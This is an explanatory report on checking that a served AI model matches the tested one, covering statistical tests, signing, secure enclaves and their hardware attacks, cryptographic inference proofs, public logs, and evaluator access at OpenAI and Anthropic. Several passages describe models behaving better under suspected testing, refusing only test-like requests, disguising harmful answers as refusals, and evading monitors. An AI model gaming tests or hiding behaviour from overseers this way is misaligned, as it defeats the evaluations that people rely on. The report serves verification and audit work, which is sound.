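A host might also try to recognise test requests and send only those to the real model. A model that behaves better when it suspects a test undermines testing in the same way, but here the host arranges the difference. Well-known benchmark questions are easier to recognise than requests that look like ordinary traffic. The host also takes a risk. Chauvin and colleagues argue that selective treatment could create inconsistencies elsewhere, and that its discovery would damage the host's reputation more than an undisclosed update would.

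Hosts can make testing harder by returning less information. When Chauvin and colleagues surveyed a large gateway to many hosts' models, only 23% of the endpoints they could reach returned token probabilities. In September 2025, OpenAI began refusing requests for very short answers from GPT-4.1 through that gateway. This made this kind of monitoring more expensive, though there is no evidence that this was the purpose.

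Asking the model what it is doesn't help. Cai and colleagues found that models may name their family correctly but gave reliable answers about their size or precision less than 5% of the time. A system prompt can tell a model to claim to be a different one. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026) reports that other researchers have fine-tuned a weaker model to imitate a stronger one's answers in such audits.

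Legitimate differences in how hosts run a model can also cause false alarms. Cai and colleagues sent 100 requests to several hosts with the randomness switched off and ran the same models themselves, and the outputs never matched exactly. If the tester's reference comes from a single configuration, an honest host may fail. *API-TAIL* (2026) therefore sets its alarm threshold using a pool of legitimate configurations, and checks it on 26 endpoints that it treats as honest. Accepting more configurations makes it harder to catch a substitute that is similar to one of them.

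The result of a test also depends on its prompts. Most of these tests send harmless text, such as fragments of Wikipedia articles. If the host switched off filter 4, answers to those prompts would probably stay the same, and the test would pass although the safety claim had become false. A test of this kind can detect a missing filter only if it sends requests that the filter should stop. The most direct check would be to send the requests in T to the live service and count again, but M's buyer doesn't have T, and sending hundreds of harmful requests could get an ordinary customer's account closed. Secure hardware can in principle confirm what a server has loaded without sampling its answers, as the next section explains.

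### Permission to test

The customer contract may also restrict testing. Abraham and Bucknall judge that six of the nine developers restrict benchmarking in their terms of service. Cohere's terms forbid using its service "for any other benchmarking or competitive purposes". The other five (OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Mistral and xAI) more broadly forbid using their services to compete with them. Together AI, the host that discloses precision, forbids competitive analysis and benchmarking.

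It is debatable whether the broader clauses restrict benchmarking. A hospital that checks whether M has changed isn't building a rival to M, and a court might well agree. But a cautious lawyer could still advise against publishing the results. Companies do enforce these clauses. In July 2025 Anthropic cut off OpenAI's access to Claude under one of them, and benchmarking was among its concerns, according to press reports. That dispute was between direct competitors, so it is weak evidence of how a company would treat an academic.

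Abraham and Bucknall propose a legal safe harbour for people who test models in good faith for research, auditing or governance. They would also require companies to log changes to components such as prompts and filters, update their documentation when behaviour drifts past a set threshold, and repeat safety tests after a large change in capabilities or refusals. They offer their thresholds only as examples, and acknowledge that a company could tune its model to look stable on the tests the rule specifies.

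### Weights that people download

Suppose the developer also publishes M-3's weights on a repository, a website that stores models for download. The buyer can run the model without relying on a host's servers, and can compare the downloaded file's digest with the published one. But the published digest has to come from somewhere other than the repository, such as the developer's own website, because anyone who can replace the file on the repository can probably replace a digest displayed beside it.

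A model usually arrives as a folder containing the weights, settings, a tokenizer (which splits text into tokens) and sometimes program code. The folder often also includes a chat template, which arranges the user's messages for the model and may insert a default system prompt. The repository, or somebody who has broken into the developer's account there, could change M's behaviour by editing only the template. Even without an attack, the developer may upload a new version under the old name. A buyer can avoid unexpected changes by requesting a specific revision instead of the latest.

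Software often fetches a model by its account name and model name. If the developer deletes or renames its account and the repository lets somebody else register the old name, that person can upload a different model at the same address. Programs written years earlier would then download the new model without any visible error.

Some model file formats are dangerous to open. Python's pickle format, which many older models use, stores instructions for rebuilding the model, and the computer carries them out when it loads the file. An attacker can add other instructions, for example to steal passwords. The newer safetensors format holds only the model's numbers and a description of how they are arranged, so loading it shouldn't run any code.

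Model signing can detect replaced and altered files. The developer's software lists the digests of the files in the model folder and signs the list, using the developer's own key or a service such as Sigstore. Checking the folder against the list reveals edited templates as well as altered weights, provided that the list covers every file and the buyer knows which signer to expect. The signer matters because someone who has taken over an abandoned account can also produce a valid signature.

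Instead of the original files, many people download smaller, quantized versions of popular models, which volunteers make so that the models run on ordinary computers. A converted copy has a different digest even if the volunteer made no mistakes, so the buyer can't use the developer's signature to verify it. The buyer has to trust the volunteer, or convert the original and test the result.

The original weights of M-3 also come without the rest of the service, including system prompt 12 and filter 4. The announced compliance rate applied to M with both in place. Buyers who run the weights themselves have to supply their own safeguards and measure how well they work, as a host would.

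## Can cryptography or secure hardware replace trust in these parties?

M's buyer can use statistical tests to check whether the host's answers look like M-3's, but these tests give weak protection against a host that tries to deceive. Two other methods check the computation itself. With secure hardware, a chip signs a statement about the software on the host's server. With a cryptographic proof, the host shows mathematically that a particular model produced a particular answer. Under either method, the buyer no longer has to trust some of the original parties but has to trust some new ones.

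### How a chip vouches for software

Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, describe a secure enclave as "a small, shielded, encrypted computer inside a computer". The hardware encrypts the enclave's memory and is meant to keep even the machine's owner out. Remote attestation lets a distant buyer find out what the enclave is running, in three steps:

1. While the enclave starts up, the hardware hashes each piece of software before running it. It keeps a running digest, where new digest = hash(old digest, hash(next piece)). If anybody changes, removes or reorders a piece, the final digest comes out different.
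2. The chip signs the final digest with a private key that depends on a secret built in at the factory. The signed statement also contains a random number that the buyer has just sent, so the host can't reuse an old statement.
3. The buyer checks the signature with the chip maker's public key, then compares the digest with the published value for the software they expect.

The host could still show the buyer an attestation from one machine and answer from another. To prevent this, the enclave creates a new pair of encryption keys and includes the public key in the attestation. The buyer encrypts each request with that key, so only the attested enclave can decrypt it.

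For M, the expected software would be a program that loads only M-3, system prompt 12 and filter 4. If the check passes, the buyer no longer has to trust the host about these three items. But the attestation doesn't cover the filter if it runs on a separate server.

The published digest is useful only if someone has reviewed the program it identifies. A program that loads M-3 correctly but forwards every tenth request to a cheaper model also has a digest, and the chip will sign it. A reviewer has to read the source code, then build the program and confirm that the result has the published digest. Most buyers can't do this, so they must also trust the reviewer.

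### A safety test inside an enclave

Schnabl and colleagues at the University of Cambridge designed Attestable Audits for a developer and an auditor who don't trust each other. The developer won't hand over its weights, and the auditor won't reveal its test questions because the developer could train on them. So both encrypt their material and send it to an enclave that neither controls.

The enclave runs the auditor's test program against the model, with both sandboxed so that neither can tamper with the rest of the enclave. It signs a statement that ties the digests of the model, the test program and the questions to an overall result, and publishes it in a log. When a customer uses the model, a second enclave looks up this entry and starts only if the digest of its own model matches. With each answer, the customer gets a signed record of the model, the request, the answer and the test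 score. Applied to M, this would link the tested snapshot to the served one.

The prototype ran Llama-3.1-8B, a small model from Meta, on Amazon's Nitro Enclaves. Schnabl and colleagues had to compress the model to 4-bit precision to fit it into memory. They tested it with 500 prompts from each of three benchmarks, which measured general knowledge, summarization and toxic answers. The compressed model in the enclave gave toxic answers to 2.4% of the toxicity prompts, compared with 2.6% for the uncompressed model on a graphics processor, a difference of about one prompt in 500.

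The enclave produced 1.84 tokens per second, while the graphics processor produced 202. The paper's introduction says the enclave costs 21.7 times as much as the graphics processor, but its price table ($5.80 against $0.12 per 100,000 tokens) makes it about 48 times. The lower figure matches the cost of an ordinary processor without an enclave, so switching to an ordinary processor multiplies the cost by about 22, and adding the enclave roughly doubles it again. Schnabl and colleagues expect that newer graphics processors with built-in enclave support could reduce the overhead to about five times, though they hadn't tested this.

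For models much larger than the prototype's, the design lets a developer test a compressed copy and deploy the original, with an attestation that the copy came from the original. However, the original could still comply with more harmful requests than the copy does. For M, the buyer would need a test at the 8-bit precision that the host uses.

### Who can still cheat

In the preprint *FlashProve-Next*, independent researcher Song (2026) objects that attestation moves trust to the chip maker's keys, its firmware, and the chip's resistance to attackers who infer secrets from side effects such as timing. A chip maker that misused its keys could sign a false statement about any server. Amazon both makes the secure hardware and rents out the servers.

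Schnabl and colleagues suggest running the same test on hardware from several makers. If the buyer insists on matching results from two makers, both makers' hardware would have to fail for the buyer to accept a false result. But the weights and test questions would be in two enclaves, and breaking either one would be enough to leak them.

Physical access was a more immediate problem. In autumn 2025, academic researchers published three attacks (Battering RAM, WireTap and TEE.fail) on enclaves in Intel and AMD server processors. In each, the attacker fits a small device between the processor and its memory. The device cost about $50 for Battering RAM and less than $1,000 for the other two. The WireTap and TEE.fail teams recovered secret keys that machines use to sign attestations. Anyone with such a key can produce a valid attestation for software that isn't running. The TEE.fail team reported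 that it could also use the stolen keys to bypass the protection on Nvidia's AI processors.

Intel and AMD replied that these products are not meant to prevent attacks by people with physical access to the hardware. That is reasonable if the enclave is meant to protect a customer from other customers or from intruders on the internet. But M's buyer wants protection from the host, which has physical access to the servers. The earlier list gave {host, chip maker} and {host, attestation checker} as the failure sets for the served weights. A host willing to open its own servers could defeat the enclave alone, so {host} is also a failure set.

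A large cloud company that cheated would need several employees to keep quiet, and it would lose a great deal if caught. A small reseller has less to lose. Moving the machine to someone else's building helps only if the new keeper has no reason to cheat. A developer holding the machine could fake its own test results, and an evaluator holding it could steal the weights.

### Proving an answer with mathematics

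Cryptographic proofs don't depend on who owns the machine. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) explains that these proofs work in three stages.

First the developer publishes a commitment, a short fingerprint of M's weights. It can't change the weights afterwards without changing the fingerprint. It can "open" the commitment at chosen points, which means revealing the value at each point and proving that the value matches the commitment. The host then runs M and produces a proof that the committed weights give this answer to this request. The buyer verifies the proof using only the fingerprint, the request and the answer. If the proof is zero-knowledge, it reveals nothing else about the weights.

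Most of the work in a language model consists of sums of products, and a method called the sumcheck protocol can verify a huge sum without repeating it. Take a tiny example. The host claims that the values of

g(x, y) = 2x + 3y + xy

add up to 11 when x and y are each 0 or 1. (The four values are 0, 2, 3 and 6.) The host adds g(x, 0) and g(x, 1) and sends the resulting formula, p(x) = 5x + 3. The verifier checks that p(0) + p(1) = 3 + 8 = 11, then picks a random x, say 4, for which p(4) = 23. Now the host must show that g(4, 0) + g(4, 1) = 23. It sends q(y) = 7y + 8. The verifier checks that 8 + 15 = 23 and picks a random y, say 10. One value of g remains to check, and g(4, 10) and q(10) are both 78.

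If the host had claimed 12, it would have had to start with a false formula, such as 6x + 3. Two different straight lines meet at most once, so the false formula gives the wrong value for nearly every x the verifier might pick. The host then has to invent another false formula to hide the difference, and the last check fails unless one of the verifier's random numbers is the x where a true and a false line meet. With N possible random numbers, the chance that the false claim passes is at most 2/N. In general it is at most n × d / N, where n is the number of rounds and d the highest power in the formulas. A sum of a billion terms takes only about 30 rounds.

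In a real proof, the last check uses an opening of the commitment, so the proof depends on M's actual weights. For steps that aren't sums of products, the host proves that every input-output pair it used appears in a table of permitted pairs. The host gets the "random" numbers by hashing its own earlier messages, so it can't predict them while writing those messages, and anyone can check the finished proof without contacting the host.

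### How large a model can anyone prove?

*Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs* (South et al., 2024) describes how to use these proofs for evaluations. A company keeps its weights secret, runs the model on a public dataset, and publishes the score with a proof that the model it had committed to earned that score. ZkAudit, a system from the same year, also covers training. The company commits to its data and weights, proves that training on the data produced the weights, and can then answer an auditor's questions about either with further proofs. Neither system was practical for the largest models of the time.

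As late as September 2026, *Beyond Training* (2026), which calls the work of South and colleagues foundational, found that none of the four vendors it studied offered such proofs. It estimated that the overhead for leading models was orders of magnitude too high to be commercially viable. In early November, Anthropic released FlashProve, a free research prototype that it tested on Llama 4 Maverick, a Meta model with 400 billion parameters. The model uses only about 17 billion parameters per token, so the proof takes much less computation.

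| System | Model | Tokens proved per second | Main reservation |
|---|---|---|---|
| zkLLM (2024) | 13 billion parameters | about 2.5 | Small model by 2026 standards |
| VerInf | Llama 4 Maverick, 400 billion | about 0.02 | 14.3 hours for 1,000 tokens |
| Attestable (2026) | Gemma 4, 31 billion | 53 | Company's own figure, code unpublished |
| FlashProve (2026) | Llama 4 Maverick, 400 billion | about 110 | At most 1,024 tokens at a time |
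| Sable (2026) | Qwen2.5, 32 billion | about 44 | Not zero-knowledge |

The figures for zkLLM and Attestable come from Xia and colleagues, who warn that such results aren't directly comparable because the hardware and security levels differ. The VerInf figures come from Anthropic's report on FlashProve, as Infobae's *Anthropic creó un sistema que permite comprobar qué modelo de IA escribió* (2026) relays it. In *Sable*, Solberg (2026) measured the last system at 92.5 seconds to prove 4,096 tokens on one graphics processor.

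Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026) reports that making FlashProve's proofs takes about 72 times as much processor time as ordinary use of the model, and about 94 times at the heaviest load tested. Each proof is about 19 megabytes, and checking it takes 17 seconds on 24 processor threads. The rate of 110 tokens per second applies to requests processed in batches. *Maverick* (2026), which presents a rival method, reports that a single request takes 58.8 seconds. Few customers would accept that wait or the extra computation for everyday questions.

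A safety test is a much smaller job. If M were the size of Llama 4 Maverick and each of the 1,000 exchanges in T fitted into 1,024 tokens, a single graphics processor could prove all of them in about 2.6 hours, after 39 minutes of preparation. Checking the proofs one after another would take less than five hours. A developer could do this for every system card. The limit on length is a more serious problem, because an agent that works for hours on a test can use millions of tokens.

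Some researchers have also proved the score itself. *zkLLMPoT* (2026) proves a committed model's result on inputs that an auditor chooses. It took about 131 seconds for a 512-token challenge to a 13-billion-parameter model, but that time covers only some of the model's operations.

A host that sends a fifth of its traffic to a cheaper model is hard to catch by sampling. Proofs attached to individual answers would stop this, because every answer from the cheaper model would lack a valid proof. *AViD Workshop 2026* reports that proving which version of a model is running seemed feasible with current methods and commercially useful, partly because developers want to detect insiders who tamper with a model. But Mint's *What is FlashProve?* notes that Anthropic hasn't announced plans to use FlashProve in its products.

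### What a proof leaves out

Sable and FlashProve both produce proofs for an integer version of a model, in which every rounding step has one fixed result. Companies usually run models with floating-point arithmetic, where the order of a sum can change the answer. Ticong, in *Anthropic Wants to Prove Which AI Model Is Actually Answering You*, reports that Anthropic compared 192 ordinary replies from Llama 4 Maverick with the integer version, and none matched the integer model's first choice at every position. An honest host that runs the ordinary version therefore can't prove its answers if the standard requires a match at every position, and a looser standard leaves room for small deviations.

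The host could serve the integer version to everyone, but then the developer would have to repeat the safety tests on it. Solberg found that Sable's integer version of Qwen2.5 chose the same next word piece as the original 86.3% of the time. Most of the differences may be harmless, but the rate of harmful answers could still differ.

Song tries to avoid this by proving samples of the ordinary computation within a tolerance. With the default settings, a host could replace just under half of the tokens in every answer and still pass. Reducing the tolerance to 10% would require about 6.6 times as much work per proof. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) also checks only part of the computation. It commits to a whole run in 5.8 milliseconds, while zkLLM needed 388.3 seconds to prove the same model's answer. These methods may be worthwhile against a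 host that cuts costs on a large scale, but they offer less protection against one that changes a few decisive words.

A proof also covers only the components in its statement. Forethought's *Notes on Inference Integrity* says that the system card for Anthropic's model Fable, published in June 2026, described a classifier on top of the model that would silently make Fable's behaviour worse if it detected somebody using Fable to develop advanced language models. A proof about the weights alone wouldn't necessarily reveal such a mechanism to a user. Hidden instructions cause a similar problem. Solberg specifies that a client must receive the whole input, including any system prompt, because a proof about a longer hidden input proves a different claim. M's host would have to show the buyer system prompt 12 or use a scheme that commits to it without revealing it.

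A buyer who relies on FlashProve must trust the people who wrote and checked the proof software, but not the chip maker or the host's staff. Anthropic's team used Lean, a program that checks mathematical proofs, to verify the protocol's security properties and a slow version of the verifier. Help Net Security reports that the team doesn't promise that the paper, the Lean version and the running code all agree, so a person has to compare them. The fast verifier that most people would use has passed every test against the slow one, but has no formal guarantee.

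Somebody also has to publish the right fingerprint. If a model's weights are public, anyone can recompute it. M's weights are secret, so its fingerprint comes from the developer, and the buyer needs evidence that the evaluator tested a model with the same fingerprint. Sable isn't an option for M because each Sable proof reveals a little about the weights. Solberg estimates that about 19,000 proofs would be enough to reconstruct all the weights.

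### Logs that everyone can compare

A developer could give the evaluator one fingerprint and buyers another. A public append-only log makes this harder because anyone can read it and can tell if its operator changes or removes old entries.

The log hashes its entries in pairs, then hashes the results in pairs, until one digest remains, called the root. For four entries,

root = hash( hash(hash(a), hash(b)), hash(hash(c), hash(d)) )

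To show that c is in the log, the operator sends hash(d) and the combined hash of a and b. The reader then recomputes the root and checks that it matches. For a log of a million entries, 20 digests are enough. A similarly short proof shows that today's log extends yesterday's without altering it.

A dishonest operator could still keep two logs, each of which would pass these checks. The evaluator and the buyer would discover this if they compared roots, because the two logs would have different ones. Independent "witnesses" can do this for them by signing a root only after confirming that it extends the last one they signed. If the buyer's software requires three witnesses, the operator can maintain a second log only with the help of all three. *Crypto x AI* (Allen, Anchuri and colleagues, 2026) describes blockchains as another way to avoid relying on one operator, since a group of computers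 must agree on the record. Blockchains don't keep data confidential by themselves, so a developer would put M's digest on one but keep the weights elsewhere.

Web browsers adopted public logs after the DigiNotar break-in. Chrome and Safari now require certificates for public websites to appear in these logs. The logs help only if somebody searches them. A company that does so can find certificates in its name that it never requested, which could have exposed DigiNotar's false Google certificate much earlier.

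A log of AI models would work in the same way. Suppose the developer logs one digest for M-3 but gives the evaluator a better-behaved snapshot. The evaluator's attested report then contains a digest that doesn't match the one in the log. If the developer logs both digests as M-3, anyone who reads the log can see two models under one name. The log removes the need to trust the developer to tell everyone the same thing, but it doesn't ensure that what the developer says is true.

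### Services already in use

Apple's Private Cloud Compute, which handles requests too demanding for an iPhone or other Apple device, already combines attestation with a public log. Apple publishes the software images that its servers run and records their measurements in the log, which is append-only. A user's device encrypts each request so that only servers running logged software can read it. Outside researchers can run the images on their own machines, but they can read the source code of only some components, and they rely on Apple for the chips and servers.

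Google offers a similar service, Private AI Compute. *Zero-knowledge proofs over inference*, from noze, quotes Google's technical brief and reports that the service's machines are checked against internal reference values. If those values stay inside Google, an outsider can't tell whether the approved software has changed.

Companies built these services mainly to keep their own staff and intruders from reading customers' requests. Anthropic's *Confidential Inference via Trusted Virtual Machines* likewise describes its research as a way to protect model weights and users' data. A host could use the same attestations to show that it serves the model an evaluator tested. The host would have to include a digest of the weights in the attestation, and the evaluator would have to publish the digest of the weights it tested. Abraham and Bucknall found no developer that gives the public everything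 needed to link the served model to the tested one.

### Hash, record and escrow

A proposal from August 2026 would combine several of these tools:

1. The developer publishes a hash of each deployed snapshot as part of its name, and makes the model's answers exactly repeatable.
2. The tests for the system card run in a secure enclave, which permanently records the complete transcripts and the hashes of the inputs, with an attestation.
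3. The developer places an exact copy of the deployed system in escrow and commits in advance to a schedule for its release. It could become public, for example, once openly available models surpass it on every risk that the developer tracks. Anyone could then check the hash and the transcripts.

Until the release, zero-knowledge proofs could show that particular answers came from the hidden model. For M, we assume the enclave is in a data centre independent of the developer.

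| Link | What the three steps add | Who can still break it alone |
|---|---|---|
| The training record is accurate | Outsiders can search the weights after release | Developer, data supplier |
| The tests ran on M-3 | An attested digest of the tested model | Nobody, if the chip and the test program are sound |
| The test run and scoring are correct | Complete transcripts that others can score again | Grading company, until somebody does |
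| The report omits no worse result | A record of each run in the enclave | Developer |
| The host serves M-3 with the tested safeguards | Saved answers that anyone can repeat after release | Host, until the release |
| All this still holds on 1 October | A new hash for each new snapshot | Developer, host |
| An accredited body examined M | Nothing | Any of the three certifiers |

The largest gain is in the second row, where the developer could previously have deceived everyone without help. The host must still be trusted, because a hash in a name is only a label until somebody can compare it with the model in use. Escrow gives the host a reason to be honest, since a customer who kept M's answers could later show that M-3 did not produce them. For this to work, the hash must cover the prompt and filter as well as the weights, the escrow holder must be trusted not to leak the weights early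 or lose them, and somebody must decide when the condition for release has been met.

The fourth row needs two additions. The developer could still do several runs and report only the best, because an enclave that keeps nothing between sessions can't count earlier runs. The developer should have to log each run publicly before it starts, so that an abandoned run leaves an entry without a result. The evaluator should also supply a fresh random number that determines all of M's random choices, as Solberg's clients do for their answers. The developer can then rehearse as often as it likes without knowing how the recorded run will turn out. Its chance of wrongly passing falls to that of a single run, about 24% in the earlier example, and a larger set of requests would lower it further.

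With all of this in place, the buyer could be confident that M-3 gave these answers to these requests. But M might still refuse anything that resembles a test question and comply with 4% of other harmful requests. The enclave would record M's refusals accurately, and the proofs would be valid. T might also leave out the long conversations in which M eventually complies with harmful requests. Once the escrow holder released M, outsiders could look for such failures with their own requests, but by then most customers would probably have moved to a newer model.

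## How much can an outside evaluator establish?

While customers are still using M, an outside evaluator might discover that it refuses harmful requests only when they look like tests, or that it gives in during long conversations. The evaluator could write its own requests, disguise them as ordinary traffic and read every answer. How much it can establish depends on what the developer shows it, who chooses the material, how much time it has, and what it may publish.

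An evaluator with only a customer's access to M can measure how often the model behind that access complies. It can recount the harmful answers if it has the transcripts behind the announced 0.8%, and it can look for omitted runs if it has the full logs. If someone ran a test that was never logged, the evaluator would probably learn of it only by talking to staff. After any of these examinations, the evaluator could truthfully write that it found no evidence against the developer's figure, so readers need to know what access it had before giving that statement much weight.

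The choice of material matters even when all of it is genuine. Suppose the developer has 100 batches of test transcripts, and five of them contain harmful answers that it never counted. An evaluator who picks 20 batches at random has about a 68% chance of including at least one of the five, but if the developer picks the 20, it can leave out all five.

OpenAI has supported independent tests of early model versions since GPT-4, but TecnoAndroid's *OpenAI accoglie sei valutatori di Apollo Research* reports that until recently companies called in outside evaluators only after training, close to the public launch. Evaluators who arrive that late can test the finished model but have little time to repeat a puzzling experiment or trace a behaviour to its cause.

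METR had more evidence when it reviewed a pilot risk report from Anthropic in 2025. It received existing internal documents and written answers to its questions, and it interviewed key employees. People may be franker in existing documents, since they usually write them for colleagues, and an interviewer can ask a follow-up question before anyone has prepared an answer. Still, Anthropic supplied all of this evidence. For a later review, METR could also use five passages missing from the public version of an Anthropic report. In both reviews, METR tried to mark the conclusions that rest on non-public evidence, so readers can at least see which ones they have to accept on METR's word.

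### Four levels of assurance

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) for rating how much auditors accepted from the company without checking.

| Level | What the auditor still takes from the company | Feasible in January 2026? |
|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Much of the information, with conclusions mostly about one system | Yes, as the best current practice |
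| AAL-2 | Fewer of its statements, because the auditor sees more non-public information and examines the company as a whole | A near-term goal for the leading developers |
| AAL-3 | Less again, though the auditor can't completely rule out deception | Not yet |
| AAL-4 | Nothing that could conceal a significant deception | Not yet |

An AAL-1 evaluator of M might accept the developer's word that the test access it was given leads to M-3 and that there were no other runs. An AAL-2 evaluator might read the run logs, interview the testers and ask how the company decided to release M, but it would probably still assume that the logs are complete. To rule out deception, an evaluator would need a way to discover a run that the developer had hidden.

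Brundage and colleagues want auditors to see, among other things, how a company allocates its computing power. Auditors might then notice a secret training run, which ties up many processors for a long time. They would be much less likely to notice a secret run of the tests in T, because 1,000 short exchanges may take only minutes of processor time. To detect that, they would need the advance log of runs described earlier and some assurance that nobody can run M outside the logged system. No developer is known to offer both, which helps explain why the highest level remains a research goal.

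The scale also covers more than the product on sale. Brundage and colleagues warn against judging a whole company by testing one component, since a model can do harm inside a company that never releases it. They add that a correct finding may become misleading within days or weeks. An audit should therefore list its assumptions and expire when one of them no longer holds. A finding about M-3 with filter 4 would expire when the host installed filter 5.

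The paper's many contributors include staff of METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, which do outside evaluations. They stand to gain if companies commission more audits, but they also know from experience what companies decline to show evaluators.

### Three weeks inside OpenAI

In the summer of 2026, METR and Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how humans might lose control of AI systems, tried out deeper access at OpenAI. This was separate from their investigation of the Hugging Face incident. According to Reuters' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*, each organisation sent one researcher between 21 July and 11 August to examine the system OpenAI uses to monitor its own AI agents. The researchers could read internal code and documentation and talk to some technical staff. They worked on OpenAI devices that never left the premises, and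 OpenAI employees accompanied them on site.

In three weeks, two visiting evaluators found several new vulnerabilities, which added to the results of OpenAI's own checks. They could hardly have found them by sending requests to a finished model.

OpenAI received a 61-page report, while the public got a broad summary from which OpenAI could remove sensitive information. METR and Redwood couldn't independently disclose what OpenAI had removed, although they expected more openness in future evaluations. UA.News' *Evaluators find vulnerabilities in OpenAI monitoring system*, relaying CNBC, notes that the two organisations didn't intend the pilot to give the public a full picture. That was a reasonable limit for a trial, but a reader of the summary can't tell how much more serious the full report is.

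OpenAI told the evaluators that it had since fixed all the vulnerabilities affecting the safeguards in use, but they hadn't verified this. Two outside organisations therefore support the finding that the flaws existed, while the public has only OpenAI's word that they were fixed. The findings also describe the system as it was on or before 21 July, and OpenAI was already expanding it during the visit. When the summary came out in October, the system the evaluators had examined was at least three months old.

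### Working alongside the developer's staff

On 15 October, Anthropic announced a much broader arrangement. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that six METR employees have company hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) adds that Anthropic staff can share information with them as they would with a colleague working on alignment risk (the risk that a model pursues goals its developer doesn't want). The exceptions are customer data, legally privileged information and details of how the models are built.

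Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* reports that Anthropic withholds its models' architecture from evaluators because they may also work with other companies and it fears leaks. Anthropic says it generally tries to share such details, after internal approval, when there is a strong enough reason. The embedded METR team also works separately from the rest of METR, so even METR researchers on other projects with Anthropic can't see its work.

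Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings. It can require redactions in narrow categories fixed in advance, and METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified, as long as it doesn't reveal what the passage said. This is an improvement on the summer pilot at OpenAI. Readers can find out whether METR objected to a redaction. If METR doesn't comment on one, they can reasonably guess that it found the redaction acceptable.

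Not all of Anthropic's evaluators get these terms. METR is the only one in the highest of three tiers. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, is in the lowest, where evaluators make narrow investigations and need Anthropic's approval to publish. Evaluators in the middle tier receive more information and can publish without approval, subject to redactions that they may publicly challenge. A reader who learns only that "an outside evaluator reviewed the report" can't tell which terms applied. If SecureBio published a favourable review, for example, the reader would have to consider whether Anthropic would have approved an unfavourable one.

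Anthropic compares its arrangement with METR to bank supervision, in which regulators place resident examiners inside the largest banks, though it admits the comparison is imperfect. One difference is that a bank examiner works for a public authority and has a legal right to enter, while METR has access because Anthropic agreed to it.

OpenAI followed on 16 November with agreements covering four assessors. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* and Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quote its description of their work:

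- Apollo Research will assess whether models could covertly work against their developers' intentions, and whether OpenAI would notice.
- METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, including failures that the company's tests and monitors may have missed. Within that run and the agreed access, it sets its own priorities. A second assessment, of the monitoring itself, has preliminary agreement.
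- Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, will review the tests that OpenAI uses to measure alignment.
- Goodfire, a company that studies the internal workings of models, will help to monitor and debug training runs. It will publish some findings, but OpenAI's own researchers are its main audience.

Mowshowitz says Goodfire's role looks a lot like contract work. The work may make OpenAI's models safer, but it gives outsiders less than the other three assessments, which are meant to produce conclusions about how well OpenAI's models or safeguards work.

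The table compares METR's terms at Anthropic with those of Apollo and Transluce at OpenAI. Some of Apollo's terms come from UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*, which relays TechCrunch's reporting. The details of METR's funding come from Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic laisse six experts examiner Claude de l'intérieur, mais impose des limites*. A dash marks a term that these accounts don't give.

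| Term | METR at Anthropic | Apollo at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duration | – | Four months | Six weeks, from early December |
| Models seen | Roughly what Anthropic's risk teams see, without the architecture | Selected released and unreleased models and checkpoints | A handful, including at least one internal-only model |
| Approval of evaluator's staff | – | – | OpenAI reviews and approves each person |
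| Access to employees | Employees may share information as with a colleague, with a few exceptions | Employees whom OpenAI has selected; Apollo can suggest others | – |
| Redaction | Narrow categories fixed in advance | Confidential information, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable | Intellectual property and other non-public information |
| Payment | METR takes no funding from AI companies | – | No fee; OpenAI provides computing, devices and workspace |
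| Disputes | METR may publicly challenge redactions | Apollo may explain how redactions affect its conclusions | OpenAI contact, then executives and a board committee |

The redaction row probably matters most to readers. OpenAI can redact "other non-public information", which could cover almost anything Transluce learns there, while Anthropic must fit a redaction into a category it named beforehand. Reuters reports that both companies had earlier sought significant control over what reviewers could publish because they feared leaking trade secrets. The fear is understandable, since evaluators may need those secrets to judge a risk. For instance, the way a developer rewards a model during training could help a competitor and also explain why the model misbehaves.

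### What Transluce can report

Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes the pilot's terms in unusual detail. Transluce staff will work at OpenAI's offices and examine how well the company's alignment tests detect behaviour such as deception, manipulation and reward hacking (getting a high score without doing the task as intended). They can read the models' raw reasoning, selected tests, safety case documents, and many transcripts from earlier training and test runs, and they can run some of their own tests.

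Outside evaluators have plenty to examine. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* describes fixed sets of tests for failures the company already knows about, such as agents that get around restrictions or mislead users. The company is still working to cover longer interactions and realistic research tasks. An outside evaluator might find that a test misses the behaviour it is named after, or that no test covers a behaviour that appears in the transcripts.

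Transluce has editorial control of its report, but it can't publish results about internal-only models. Suppose M's developer also had an unreleased successor, M-4, and an evaluator working under these terms found that M-4 disguised harmful answers as refusals. The public report could discuss only M-3. A reader who didn't know about the restriction might take the report as reassurance about every model the developer runs. The full findings would still go to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, so people with authority over the company would know, but the public would depend on them to act.

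Transluce can ask for more access during the pilot, and OpenAI decides whether to grant it. The public report will list what Transluce requested, what OpenAI approved or declined, and how this affected the conclusions. Publishing this does OpenAI little harm if it has nothing to hide. Under the same rule, if M's developer refused its evaluator's request for the logs of all test runs, a buyer would know that nobody outside the developer had checked for omitted runs.

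Transluce will document the conditions of its work using AEF-1, a standard from the AI Evaluator Forum on minimum operating conditions for evaluators. A shared standard makes reports easier to compare because readers can look for the same information in each one. AEF-1 is similar to the checklists for test reports discussed earlier, but it covers the relationship between evaluator and developer. On 14 October, METR separately proposed that developers should allow private staff interviews, timely publication of assessments, and openness about access limits and redactions. Even under such conditions, an evaluator may reach a wrong conclusion, and it must still work within any restrictions it documents.

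Transluce describes the access in the first pilot as "not comparable" to an employee's. It plans a more complete assessment in early 2027 with broader access, though the details of that access are not yet settled.

### Talking to employees

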